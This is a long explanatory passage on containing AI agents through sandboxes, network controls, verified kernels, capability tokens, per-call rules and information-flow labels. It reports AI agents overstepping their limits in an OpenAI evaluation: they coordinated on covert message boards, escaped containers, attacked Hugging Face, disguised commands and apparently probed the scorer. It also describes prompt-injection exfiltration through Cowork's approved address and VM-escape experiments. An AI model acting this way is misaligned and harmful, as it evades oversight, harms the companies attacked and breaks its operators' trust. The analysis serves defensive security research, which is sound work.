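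All four forms offer a guarantee in the strict sense: whatever the program does, it can use only the permitted files and addresses, as long as the enforcing components work correctly and the settings are as intended. In a stronger form, fewer or smaller components have to work correctly, but the settings still determine what the program can use. For example, a program inside a virtual machine can still read salaries if the settings give it access to the payroll folder.

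### Outgoing traffic and secrets

Limits on outgoing traffic are called egress controls. Typically, the sandbox has no direct route to the internet. It sends requests to a proxy, a program that forwards traffic, and the proxy checks each destination against a list of approved addresses.

Outgoing traffic includes name lookups as well as web requests. Before a computer connects to a website, it asks a name server for the site's numerical address, and that query may go to an outside server. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model in September 2026 after an agent used the name system to reach an outside chatbot. A rule about web addresses would not have covered that path.

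Secrets such as passwords and access keys are safer outside the sandbox. If the mail password never enters the sandbox, a script running there cannot leak it, whether the script results from a malicious email, a careless user or a mistake by the model. The assistant can still send mail, because a program outside the sandbox can hold the password and add it to requests that the policy permits. An attacker who hijacked the assistant could misuse the mail service during the session, but couldn't steal the password and use it later from somewhere else.

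Sometimes the isolated program needs a credential of its own. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a single-session token with narrower permissions. Anthropic says an administrator can revoke this token without revoking the user's own access.

### Three designs at Anthropic

Anthropic isolates each of its three main agent products differently, partly because the products' users differ in how well they can judge what an agent is about to do.

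When Claude runs code in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files disappear after the session. The code can't reach the user's computer. This setup mainly protects Anthropic's infrastructure, and its customers from one another. However, the agent has no lasting workspace and can't work directly on the user's local files.

Claude Code runs on a programmer's computer and at first needed human approval to write files, run commands or use the network. After approval fatigue set in, Anthropic added a sandbox based on Seatbelt or bubblewrap. By default, the sandbox lets the agent read files, write only inside the project folder, and use no network. Permission prompts fell by 84 per cent. Such broad read access is tolerable largely because the network is closed. If a programmer approves a connection, the agent might send out anything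 it can read.

Cowork's users are not expected to understand shell commands, so Anthropic put Cowork's code in a virtual machine on the user's desktop, using the hypervisor that comes with macOS or Windows. On the host's disk, the machine can access only the folder the user selects and a settings folder. The user's folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. A link inside the permitted folder can point to a file elsewhere, so the software must follow the link before it checks whether the location is allowed.

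Cowork has six main isolation mechanisms. Only the two that operate outside the guest's kernel would survive an agent taking full control of the guest.

The same isolation prevents companies' security software, which runs on the host, from inspecting the inside of the virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't live monitoring.

Anthropic also had to decide where to run the agent loop. In Cowork's first version, the loop ran inside the virtual machine, and no process outside had the authority to grant an exception. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive prompt injection or a careless approval can lead it to run a command outside the sandbox.

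The first version of Cowork was safer in this respect but fragile. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent failed too, so it couldn't help the user with the error. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved out local tool servers, which connect the agent to other software on the computer, partly because some of them have to work with processes on the host.

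Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, since the virtual machine still controls file and network access for any code the agent runs. That is right for code, but the loop now handles the model's output on the host, so the guarantee also depends on the loop handling that output safely and sending every script into the virtual machine. The tool servers on the host have whatever access the user or administrator has given them, and Anthropic treats them like any other software a user might install.

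### A leak through an approved address

Cowork must contact Anthropic's service to function, so its proxy allowed traffic to `api.anthropic.com`. That service also stores files, and anyone with an account can upload to it.

An outside researcher or organisation reported to Anthropic an attack that this made possible. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy let the request through because the destination was on its list, and the files reached the attacker's Anthropic account without any escape from the virtual machine.

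A request to an online service has at least three parts that matter here: the address, the function it calls, and the account in whose name it is made. We could write this as

> request = (address, function, account)

The proxy checked only the first part, so by approving one address, Anthropic had approved every function available there, for every account. Anthropic now thinks of an entry on such a list as a capability, a permission to use a resource in particular ways. Each entry grants access to every function reachable at its address, including those nobody considered when adding it.

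Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine. The attacker's key no longer works, so uploads can go only to the user's own account. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch material from elsewhere. It runs inside the virtual machine because a Cowork request looks like any other customer's request once it reaches the server.

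The proxy runs in the guest, so a program that took over the guest's kernel could presumably interfere with it. The check on accounts would then be weaker than the hypervisor's limits, although it is the check that stops this leak.

Many ordinary addresses pose the same problem. A code-sharing site also accepts uploads, and so does a company's document store, where outside contractors may be able to see an employee's folder. An administrator who approves an address so that an agent can download something should find out what else the address accepts.

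Anthropic found that the standard isolation components held across its products, but its own proxy failed. A new proxy has not been through the years of attacks and repairs that standard components have.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI ran training and evaluation tasks in separate containers with tight limits on network access. Agents often need software packages, so OpenAI gave them a package service, an internal server that fetched and stored packages from public libraries. According to OpenAI's technical report, the service was meant to let agents install packages with less direct contact with the internet. The design assumed that the service would only supply packages and that agents using it would remain separate from one another.

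The separation between agents failed first. In May 2026, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. They didn't need to exploit a vulnerability, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials that let them leave messages. Later that month, agents used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw both the messages and some of the forbidden traffic.

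In June, agents gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation whose agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI then took the compromised server offline, removed the shared credentials from new tasks, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had built a new message board on the package service.

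METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents could use the new board with only the permissions needed to install packages. METR understood that the service's makers had not explicitly designed it to keep its users apart. OpenAI had blocked the paths it knew about, but still gave supposedly isolated agents a service where they could leave traces for one another.

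The board grew fast. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. One of them tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outgoing network controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through the package service, which was allowed to make requests that the agent was not.

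Agents then found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them along with flaws in the company's systems. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Agents also attacked OpenAI itself. On 19 July they used a known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of the machine running it, then gained administrator access to a research cluster. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out that OpenAI had rebuilt the package service earlier that month without fixing the flaw, which had been public for weeks.

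Some of the pressure on the sandbox came from the tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents were highly persistent and ran with reduced safeguards, and when a task was impossible they had plenty of time to examine their surroundings.

The reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks, while METR concludes that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. In both accounts, the same assumptions about the package service failed.

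Agents disguised some of the commands they ran in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. This affects how far a sandbox's records can be trusted. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors ultimately used. It is unclear from the two reports how these findings fit together. It is safer to record commands outside the sandbox, at the point where they run, so that programs inside cannot rewrite the record.

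As part of its first response on 20 July, OpenAI moved all research tasks of this type into small virtual machines and cut off their outgoing network access. It later removed the package service from that environment.

### Can a sandbox hold a capable model?

Schneier (2026) writes in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that the approach "won't work". He is reporting someone else's experiment, in which an agent running OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out of ordinary virtual machines. The experimenter concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many places to attack, and that even a harmless-looking feature such as a display adds more.

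Commenters on the post add some second-hand detail. One describes a run against Firecracker in which the agent froze the machine but didn't escape, though it might have with more time. Another reports that a maintainer of QEMU, a program that emulates hardware, traced one flaw to a feature needed only for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. If these accounts are right, a virtual machine's security depends heavily on how much device software it exposes. The failed escape doesn't show that Firecracker is safe, because Anderson's remark about tiger teams applies here too.

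Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had breached the boundary of Anthropic's own sandbox tooling. But Anthropic was checking its own work, and the monitors may have missed a breach.

Even good tooling gives no protection if it is misconfigured. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that three Claude models broke into the systems of three real companies during cybersecurity tests in 2026, after Anthropic's testing partner made a configuration error. Anthropic reports that each incident involved a single instance of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents.

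In Green's account of the OpenAI incident, the agents ran separately but used their one permitted outside connection as a shared message board, where they divided up work. Stronger sandboxes don't solve this problem. Green also cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on self-copying prompt injections, although nobody has yet seen one in the wild. An agent can therefore influence another through any store that one can write to and the other reads. For example, two office assistants in separate virtual machines are not isolated from each other if they share a mailbox.

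*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the incident does not show that containment itself is ineffective. In addition to the incomplete mediation, it classifies the shared storage as a failure to control information flow and the use of package access for arbitrary internet requests as a breach of least privilege. It recommends applying these principles across the whole boundary, including shared services and indirect paths, but acknowledges that this is difficult, especially when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

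This is a good reply about the package service. If a sandbox lets a service act for an agent, the service is part of the boundary, and developers have to examine it as such. The reply is less reassuring about the kernel flaw of 19 July or the escapes that Schneier relays, because in those cases the software enforcing the boundary was itself flawed. Developers can respond by exposing less software to the agent or by proving that the exposed software is correct.

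Training or instructing a model to stay inside the sandbox also helps. Anthropic's Siren is a set of more than 1,700 tests, each with a deliberate flaw in the sandbox. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that four recent Claude models looked or reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios and misused what they found in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent, and that these rates do not estimate behaviour in real use. Stating the sandbox's rules in the system prompt reduced the rate at which recent models looked or reached outside to about 2 per cent or less, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). Such instructions, and model-based checks on commands, make violations less frequent but do not guarantee that a model stays inside.

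After its incident, OpenAI similarly reported that using the software and system prompt from its public products could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure in these evaluations more than a hundredfold. That would have made the attack much less likely without removing any of the paths it used.

### What a verified kernel adds

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does very little. It manages memory, running programs and the messages between them, and leaves file systems and most device drivers to ordinary programs outside it. The result is about 10,000 lines of code, small enough for a complete mathematical proof. Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed the first version of that proof in 2009.

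The main theorem compares the kernel's C code with a specification, a precise mathematical description of what the kernel should do. Its core can be written as

> behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

The proof shows that the kernel's C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow, for any input and any sequence of system calls. It also rules out whole classes of error, such as writing past the end of a memory region. A program checks each step of the proof, so readers don't have to trust that a human reviewer followed thousands of pages of argument.

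Researchers also proved security properties of the specification, since a correct implementation of a bad specification would be little use. seL4 controls access with capabilities, which are unforgeable permissions held by each program. The integrity theorem shows that a program cannot change data unless its capabilities permit it. A later theorem establishes a form of noninterference, under which information passes between separated parts of the system only where the policy allows. For some processors, a further proof connects the C code to the machine code that runs, so the guarantees do not depend on trusting the compiler that translates one into the other.

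The assumptions matter as much here as in any other guarantee:

- The processor and memory behave as the proof's model of them describes. A hardware flaw can defeat a correct kernel.
- The start-up code and a small amount of hand-written low-level code are correct.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are trusted, or separate hardware restricts them.
- Whoever sets up the system has handed out the capabilities as intended. If the configuration gives the agent access to the payroll, seL4 will faithfully provide it.
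- The noninterference proof covers only the channels in its model, which leaves out timing.

A timing channel carries information through how long operations take. For example, two programs may share a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. In each time interval, one program can signal a bit by using the cache heavily or leaving it alone, and the other can read that bit by measuring whether its own work slows down. No message passes between them. Researchers have designed ways to clear or divide such shared resources, but these methods depend on what the hardware allows.

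The proofs also cover only particular processors and configurations. A product that uses seL4 on another processor, or with features outside the proof, has only part of the guarantee. To run ordinary software, developers usually run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4, along with programs that imitate its devices. If an agent takes over that Linux system completely, the proof still limits what the virtual machine can access, but any program that serves several virtual machines must also be correct.

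In December 2025, Amazon Web Services announced the Nitro Isolation Engine with its Graviton5 processors. Amazon says it has formally verified that this component keeps customers' virtual machines isolated from one another. Verifying one small component is more realistic than verifying a whole hypervisor, but the isolation holds only if the rest of the hypervisor can't bypass that component. Customers would still have to check which hardware, settings and channels the proof covers.

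A verified kernel might have prevented the step in the OpenAI incident that relied on a Linux flaw. It would not have prevented the message board, because noninterference rules out only the flows that the policy forbids, and a policy that lets two agents write to and read from the same package service permits a flow between them.

The office assistant has the same problem. Suppose it runs in a virtual machine on a proven kernel, with the mail password kept outside and every address blocked except the company's mail service. A malicious script can no longer contact the stranger directly. But if `read_file` can still open the payroll file and the mail service accepts outside recipients, the assistant can email the file to the stranger through the approved service, even though every part of the sandbox works. The directory rule would stop that message, and leaving the payroll folder out of the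 sandbox would prevent the assistant from reading the file at all. However, when the user wants the payroll file sent to an accountant outside the company, the assistant needs both the file and the outside recipient, and a sandbox that allows both can't block the same email to the stranger.

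## Restricting which tools and resources an agent can use

A sandbox fails in the accountant's case because it limits files and recipients separately. If F is the set of files the assistant can open and R the set of people it can write to, the sandbox permits every pair in F × R. A user who lets the assistant send the payroll file to the accountant and a price list to a customer therefore also lets it send the payroll file to the customer.

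Finer permissions can specify which files may go to which recipients. For example, if the mail tool accepts a reference to a file, so that the contents never enter the model's context, a rule can allow the agent to send a particular file to a particular accountant and block every other combination.

### Inherited permissions and capabilities

Most software gets its permissions from the user's identity, so any program a user starts can do whatever that user can do. Security researchers call this ambient authority, because the permissions cover anything the program attempts, whether or not its job requires it. An AI office assistant running under its user's account can access the payroll folder as well as the inbox, even when its task doesn't involve salaries.

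Capabilities, which seL4 uses, are an alternative. Each capability designates a single resource and the operations allowed on it, and a program can use only the resources it holds capabilities for. Dennis and Van Horn introduced the idea in 1966. An open file in Unix is similar to a capability, because a program that receives a file already opened for reading can read it without having the right to open any other file.

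Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) uses a "nearly true story" to explain why the difference matters. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to SYSX because it kept usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. One user chose the billing file for the debugging output. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

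The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and a file name didn't show which authority it should use. GNU's *confused deputy* page attributes the problem to separating designation (naming a thing) from authorisation (having permission to use it). A capability combines the two. With capabilities, the user would have given the compiler permission to write to the output file, but could not have given it permission to write to the billing file without already having that permission.

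An encyclopedia entry hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university, goes a little too far when it states that capability systems protect against the problem while systems based on access lists do not. Even with access lists, the compiler's programmers could have checked the user's own permissions before opening the file. But they would have had to do this for every file name a user could supply, and missing one would have left the compiler vulnerable.

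The malicious email puts the assistant in the same position as the compiler. The stranger has no access to the payroll file and only supplies text that mentions it. When the assistant requests the file, the file server checks the user's account, as designed, and returns the file because the user is allowed to read it.

However, capabilities help an agent less than they would have helped the compiler. The compiler's code could have used one permission only for debugging output and the other only for statistics, but a language model can't reliably separate the user's request from the stranger's email. If the assistant holds capabilities for both the payroll file and outside mail, an injected instruction can still lead it to use them together. The dependable protection is to withhold permissions from the assistant.

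### Removing tools from the list

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server sends the agent a list of tools and runs the ones it calls. A proxy between the agent and the server can remove tools from the list, so the descriptions of those tools never enter the model's context. The proxy must also check calls, because a model may call a tool that isn't on its list if it guesses the name or an injected instruction supplies it.

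In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) built such a proxy and compared it with instructions in a prompt. The study used a registry of 507 tools and wrote 200 tasks by hand to tempt an agent into using a tool outside its role. In one task, someone claiming to be the finance chief demanded an urgent refund from an agent meant for analytics. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

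| Model | No guidance | List of permitted tools in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5 | 37.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5 | 11.5 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the design of the proxy and would hold for any model. The rates of 48.5 to 68.5 per cent come from runs in which the models had no guidance on which tools were off limits. Uppala's abstract, however, suggests that these models were told not to use the forbidden tools, and *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites the rates as the result of prompt-only control. The rates with prompting were 4.0 to 37.0 per cent.

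Uppala also forced the models to call a tool on every task, so they could not refuse, and the rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. All three models are small, and the study has a single author. Still, the list in the prompt helped very unevenly. When a request only implied the forbidden action, Qwen chose a forbidden tool in 58 per cent of tasks with the list and 52 per cent without it.

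Removing tools doesn't make a model use the remaining ones sensibly. In another test, Uppala let the models decide whether to call a tool and gave each one 100 requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy. With the forbidden tools removed, Llama still called a tool for 71 per cent of these requests, Qwen for 14 per cent and Haiku for 1 per cent. On 140 legitimate requests, Llama succeeded more often with the shortened list than with the prompt (82.1 against 77.9 per cent), but Qwen succeeded less often (48.6 against 60.7 per cent).

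The guarantee assumes that nobody has forged the signed token stating the agent's role or tampered with the registry. It covers only the agent's own calls. If a permitted tool passes work to another agent with broader permissions, the proxy does not limit what the second agent does.

### Narrow credentials and delegation

Claude Cowork's session token is a credential limited in scope and lifetime. The office assistant's software could likewise hold a token that the calendar service accepts only for reading and only for an hour.

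A token can only be as specific as the permissions the service offers. Mail services, for instance, commonly offer a permission to send mail but not one to send mail only to a particular person, so another mechanism has to limit the recipients.

Cancelling a permission before it expires may not take effect immediately, because software often caches permissions to save time. In a test system that Lee and Lee built for exchanging trade data, 99 requests got through after cancellation with a five-second cache, and 591 with a thirty-second cache. Giving permissions a short expiry time limits the damage if cancellation is slow or fails.

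An agent may also pass part of its work to a second agent. The safe rule is that delegation can only narrow a permission. Macaroons, a token format published in 2014, enforce this with a chain of codes. HMAC is a function that turns a key and a message into a short code, which nobody without the key can compute. The issuer starts with a secret key K, and each holder can add a restriction:

> s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
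>
> sᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(sᵢ, new restriction)

The holder passes on the list of restrictions but only the latest code. Anyone can add a restriction by computing the next code, but removing one would require an earlier code, which the recipient doesn't have and can't work out. The issuer knows K, so it can recompute the whole chain and check that every restriction holds. An assistant whose token allows mail to the manager can give a helper a version that expires at noon, and the helper can't remove the time limit.

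Narrowing limits what the helper does but not how it influences other agents. Suppose the assistant gives a second agent only `read_mail` and asks it for a summary. If the stranger's email takes over the second agent, that agent still can't send anything, but its summary goes back to the assistant, which can. Lee and Lee point out that an agent can also leak information the other way, by passing data it is allowed to hold to a helper that has no permission to fetch it.

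### Rules on each call

A rule that checks a call's arguments can permit some uses of a tool and block others. Cedar is an open-source language for such rules, developed by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In AWS's AgentCore service, a gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call that passes through it against a set of Cedar rules. For the office assistant, one might read:

```
permit (
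  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"send_mail",
  resource
)
when {
  context.input.to == "manager@company.example" &&
  !(context.input has cc)
};
```

The rule lets a logged-in user's agent call `send_mail` if the only recipient is the manager. The last condition prevents the agent from copying anyone else, and if the tool had a blind-copy field, the rule would have to restrict that too. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the gateway denies any call that no rule permits, and a matching prohibition overrides every permission. If the `send_mail` rule is the only one, the gateway therefore blocks `read_file`.

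Some rules also depend on who the user is. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a rule can trust facts about the user, which come from a signed token that the model can't alter, but must restrict the tool's arguments, which the model writes. In addition to checking arguments, the gateway works out which tools the rules would always deny and leaves them off the list it sends the agent.

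Cedar rules have no loops or side effects, so the gateway can evaluate them quickly and software can analyse them mathematically. However, a rule can now also call a classifier and compare its score with a threshold, as Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* demonstrates. Such a rule contains a model-side check, and the gateway can't make the classifier's score more reliable.

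*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses similar rules but lets them change during a task. If a user asks the assistant to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email, nobody can tell which tools it will need until it opens the email. A language model therefore writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as results come in.

A solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true, then compares the old and new rules. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P permits. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

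> A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent applies a policy change without approval only if the change narrows the set of permitted calls. If the assistant learns a colleague's address and proposes to limit messages to that address, the change takes effect at once. If an injected instruction causes the policy-writing model to propose allowing outside mail, the solver detects the expansion and Progent asks for approval. This guarantees that the set of permitted calls never grows between approvals, even if an email misleads either model. It doesn't guarantee that the initial rules were right or that the approver will decide well.

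Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on another benchmark, ASB. But Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these runs, to simulate a careless user. The results therefore measure how well a language model chose the rules, not how much the approval requirement adds. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion. Only 6 per cent of changes were expansions, so there was fairly little to review.

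*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results may lead Progent to relax its rules. Requiring approval to expand the agent's permissions prevents this only if the approver rejects malicious requests. Legitimate and malicious requests can come from the same email, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users will sometimes approve a malicious one.

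### When blocking a call helps the agent finish

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found a case where security rules made an agent more useful, although people usually expect them to make it less so. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. Its booking tools accept any well-formed request, even one that the airline's written policy forbids, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable booking, receive no error, and report success. With GPT-4o-mini, 78 per cent of failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

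The study added four checks, called gates. Each is a short piece of ordinary code that reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks it would complete five times out of five rose from 8 to 26 per cent. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but nobody has repeated that experiment, and the lower end of the confidence interval for the gain is close to zero.

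Gates can help because a wrong booking may be impossible to fix, while an agent can try something else after a rejected call. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Because the gates checked the database rather than relying on the customer's story, agents with gates handled the task correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16.

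Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. A gate for baggage rules was right in only 2 of 42 cases. A deterministic rule consistently repeats any mistake in it, so someone has to check each rule against real cases. Gates brought no improvement in the benchmark's retail section, where the tools already enforce the shop's policy.

Some of the gain may come from the explanations that accompany rejections, which Reddy and colleagues didn't test separately. They also wrote the gates and measured them on the same set of tasks. If a gate crashes, their software lets the call through. That is reasonable for an experiment on task success, but it weakens the guarantee and contradicts Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny access by default.

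### Programs that can use only what they receive

An agent that writes code can combine dozens of operations in one script. A type checker, a conservative filter that programmers already use, can examine such a script before it runs and reject it if, for instance, it adds a number to a file.

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, apply this idea to permissions. Their system, TACIT, has the agent write its actions in Scala 3, a programming language with an experimental feature called capture checking. Capabilities are ordinary values in the program, such as an object that gives access to a file. The type of each function lists the capabilities it can use. A function from text to text that writes to a file `f` has the type

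> String ->{f} String

while `String -> String` describes a pure function, one that holds no capabilities and so can't write, send or print anything.

TACIT puts the contents of secret files in a wrapper called `Classified`. Agent code can process the contents only by passing a pure function to the wrapper's `map` method, and the result is wrapped again:

```
secret.map(s => s.toUpperCase)
secret.map(s => { f.write(s); s })
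```

The compiler accepts the first line but rejects the second because the function uses `f`. If the agent prints a wrapped value, the user sees the text, but the agent's context receives only asterisks. To summarise a secret document, the agent's code can send it to a separate, trusted model with no tools, which returns a wrapped summary.

The type checker also limits how long a capability lasts. A program that requests access to a folder receives it only within a block of code. The compiler rejects code that would carry the access out of the block, for example by returning a function that reads a file later. An agent can also give a sub-agent some of its own capabilities, and the compiler rejects sub-agent code that uses any others. Odersky and colleagues have not yet evaluated this kind of delegation.

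One test of TACIT used a project containing keys and confidential documents. Each of two models ran 120 ordinary tasks with injected instructions and 11 tasks in which the user asked for secrets directly or under false pretences. With the wrapper, neither model's output contained a secret in any of its 131 trials. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5 per cent of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6 per cent. Most of the leaks came from the 11 malicious requests, and MiniMax revealed secrets in response to 8 of them.

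On their own, 131 trials without a leak would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the leak rate is below about 2.3 per cent. The stronger claim depends on the type system. The basic theory of capture checking has machine-checked proofs of correctness, but the restricted version of Scala that TACIT uses does not yet have them. The trusted computing base includes the compiler, the program that runs the code, TACIT's library and the trusted model. Someone also has to mark the right files as secret.

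Like seL4's noninterference proof, the guarantee doesn't cover timing channels. It also doesn't cover external commands. If the agent is allowed to start another program, the type checker can't control what that program does, so Odersky and colleagues recommend using a sandbox as well.

Agents lost little performance by writing typed programs. Across three models and two parts of τ²-bench, success rates were 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, MiniMax's success rate fell from 43.3 to 41.7 per cent. Results on AgentDojo were more mixed. With OpenAI's o4-mini, TACIT completed 53 per cent of the office tasks, compared with 81 per cent for CaMeL, a design that tracks data while the program runs.

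The approach could also work in languages other than Scala. *LACUNA* (2026), another system built on capture checking, would carry over to any typed language that tracks capabilities or effects and lets a running program compile new code, though few widely used languages track either.

Cedar's policies can check a call's arguments, so Odersky and colleagues understate what they do in arguing that they offer little more than access lists. But a rule on individual calls can't require code to process a secret without sending it anywhere. TACIT can enforce that requirement because its type checker examines the code between the calls.

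### What access rules leave open

To summarise today's mail, the assistant needs only `read_mail` and `send_mail`, with the rule that limits mail to the manager, so the developer can remove `read_file`, `run_code` and `save_note`. As long as every call passes through the gateway and the trusted computing base works correctly, the assistant cannot open the payroll file or write to the stranger. The stranger therefore cannot get the file, whatever the email contains.

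The stranger can still influence the summary. An injected instruction might lead the assistant to leave out a customer's complaint or to report that a supplier has new bank details. The trace then has the same two calls as a run without the injection, and only the body of the message differs.

A rule could limit the body's length or forbid web links, but no condition on the tool and its arguments separates a true summary from a false one. Shi and colleagues exclude such cases from Progent's scope, along with any other attack that needs only the permissions the task requires.

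Rules also miss information that turns up in an unexpected place. For example, a rule about the payroll file doesn't cover a salary that a colleague mentions in an ordinary email. Lee and Lee tested a rule that removes protected fields from records before a model receives them. The fields reached the model in all 105 cases when the prompt only told it about the duty to protect them, and never when the rule was in place. But the same kind of information got through in all 7 cases where it appeared outside the named fields.

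Other policies depend on more than the current call. Schneider's rule against sending after reading a file requires a record of earlier calls. A rule that no outsider may influence a payment requires a record of where the text in the payment request came from, because a request with an account number copied from an outsider's email can have the same form as one with a number copied from the company's supplier list.

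## Controlling how untrusted data influences actions

Software must track where each account number came from to tell the outsider's from the one on the supplier list. Information-flow control does this by labelling every piece of data and working out the label of anything the agent derives from it.

### Labels and joins

Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Her model orders labels by how restrictive they are. If ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂, data with label ℓ₁ may flow to a place with label ℓ₂. Any two labels have a join, written ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A set of labels with this kind of structure is called a lattice. A value computed from several inputs carries the join of their labels.

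An agent needs labels for secrecy and for trustworthiness, which computer scientists call integrity. Let R be the set of people allowed to read some data, and let t be either trusted or untrusted. Then

> (R₁, t₁) ⊔ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, t)

where t is trusted only if t₁ and t₂ both are. Only people cleared for both inputs may read the result, and one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. The office assistant's data might have these labels:

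| Data | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Anyone | Trusted |
| Today's mail | User, manager | Untrusted |
| Payroll file | User, accountant | Trusted |
| Anything derived from both the mail and the payroll file | User | Untrusted |

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives two basic rules for tool calls. The trust rule permits a consequential call, such as one that sends a message or moves money, only if everything that influenced it is trusted. The recipient rule lets a call send data only to people allowed to read it.

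In the bad trace, the context already holds the mail and the payroll file when the model asks to email the stranger, so the call carries the label ({user}, untrusted). The stranger is not an allowed reader and the call depends on untrusted data, so either rule alone would block it.

The recipient rule also blocks the summary for the manager if it contains salaries, because only the user may read anything derived from both sources. In the accountant's case, if the user starts a fresh session and asks the assistant to send the payroll file to the accountant, the label is ({user, accountant}, trusted) and the call is allowed. The rule would still block sending the same file to a customer.

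The recipient rule limits what a hijacked assistant can disclose but doesn't stop it from acting. The trust rule alone would let secret data go to the wrong person, but only when trusted data, usually the user's own request, led to the disclosure.

All of this depends on correct labels. A salary mentioned in an ordinary email still reaches the manager, because it is labeled as ordinary mail. Labels must also stay attached to data when shell commands copy files and when a later session reads notes.

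### Information flow in eleven real attacks

All eleven real attacks analysed in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* involve a failure of information flow, according to both the paper's table and its written case studies. The table also records breaches of least privilege and complete mediation, and it marks tampering with the trusted computing base and human error in two attacks each. The case studies add a breach of least privilege to the table's list for one attack, and both tampering and a breach of complete mediation for another.

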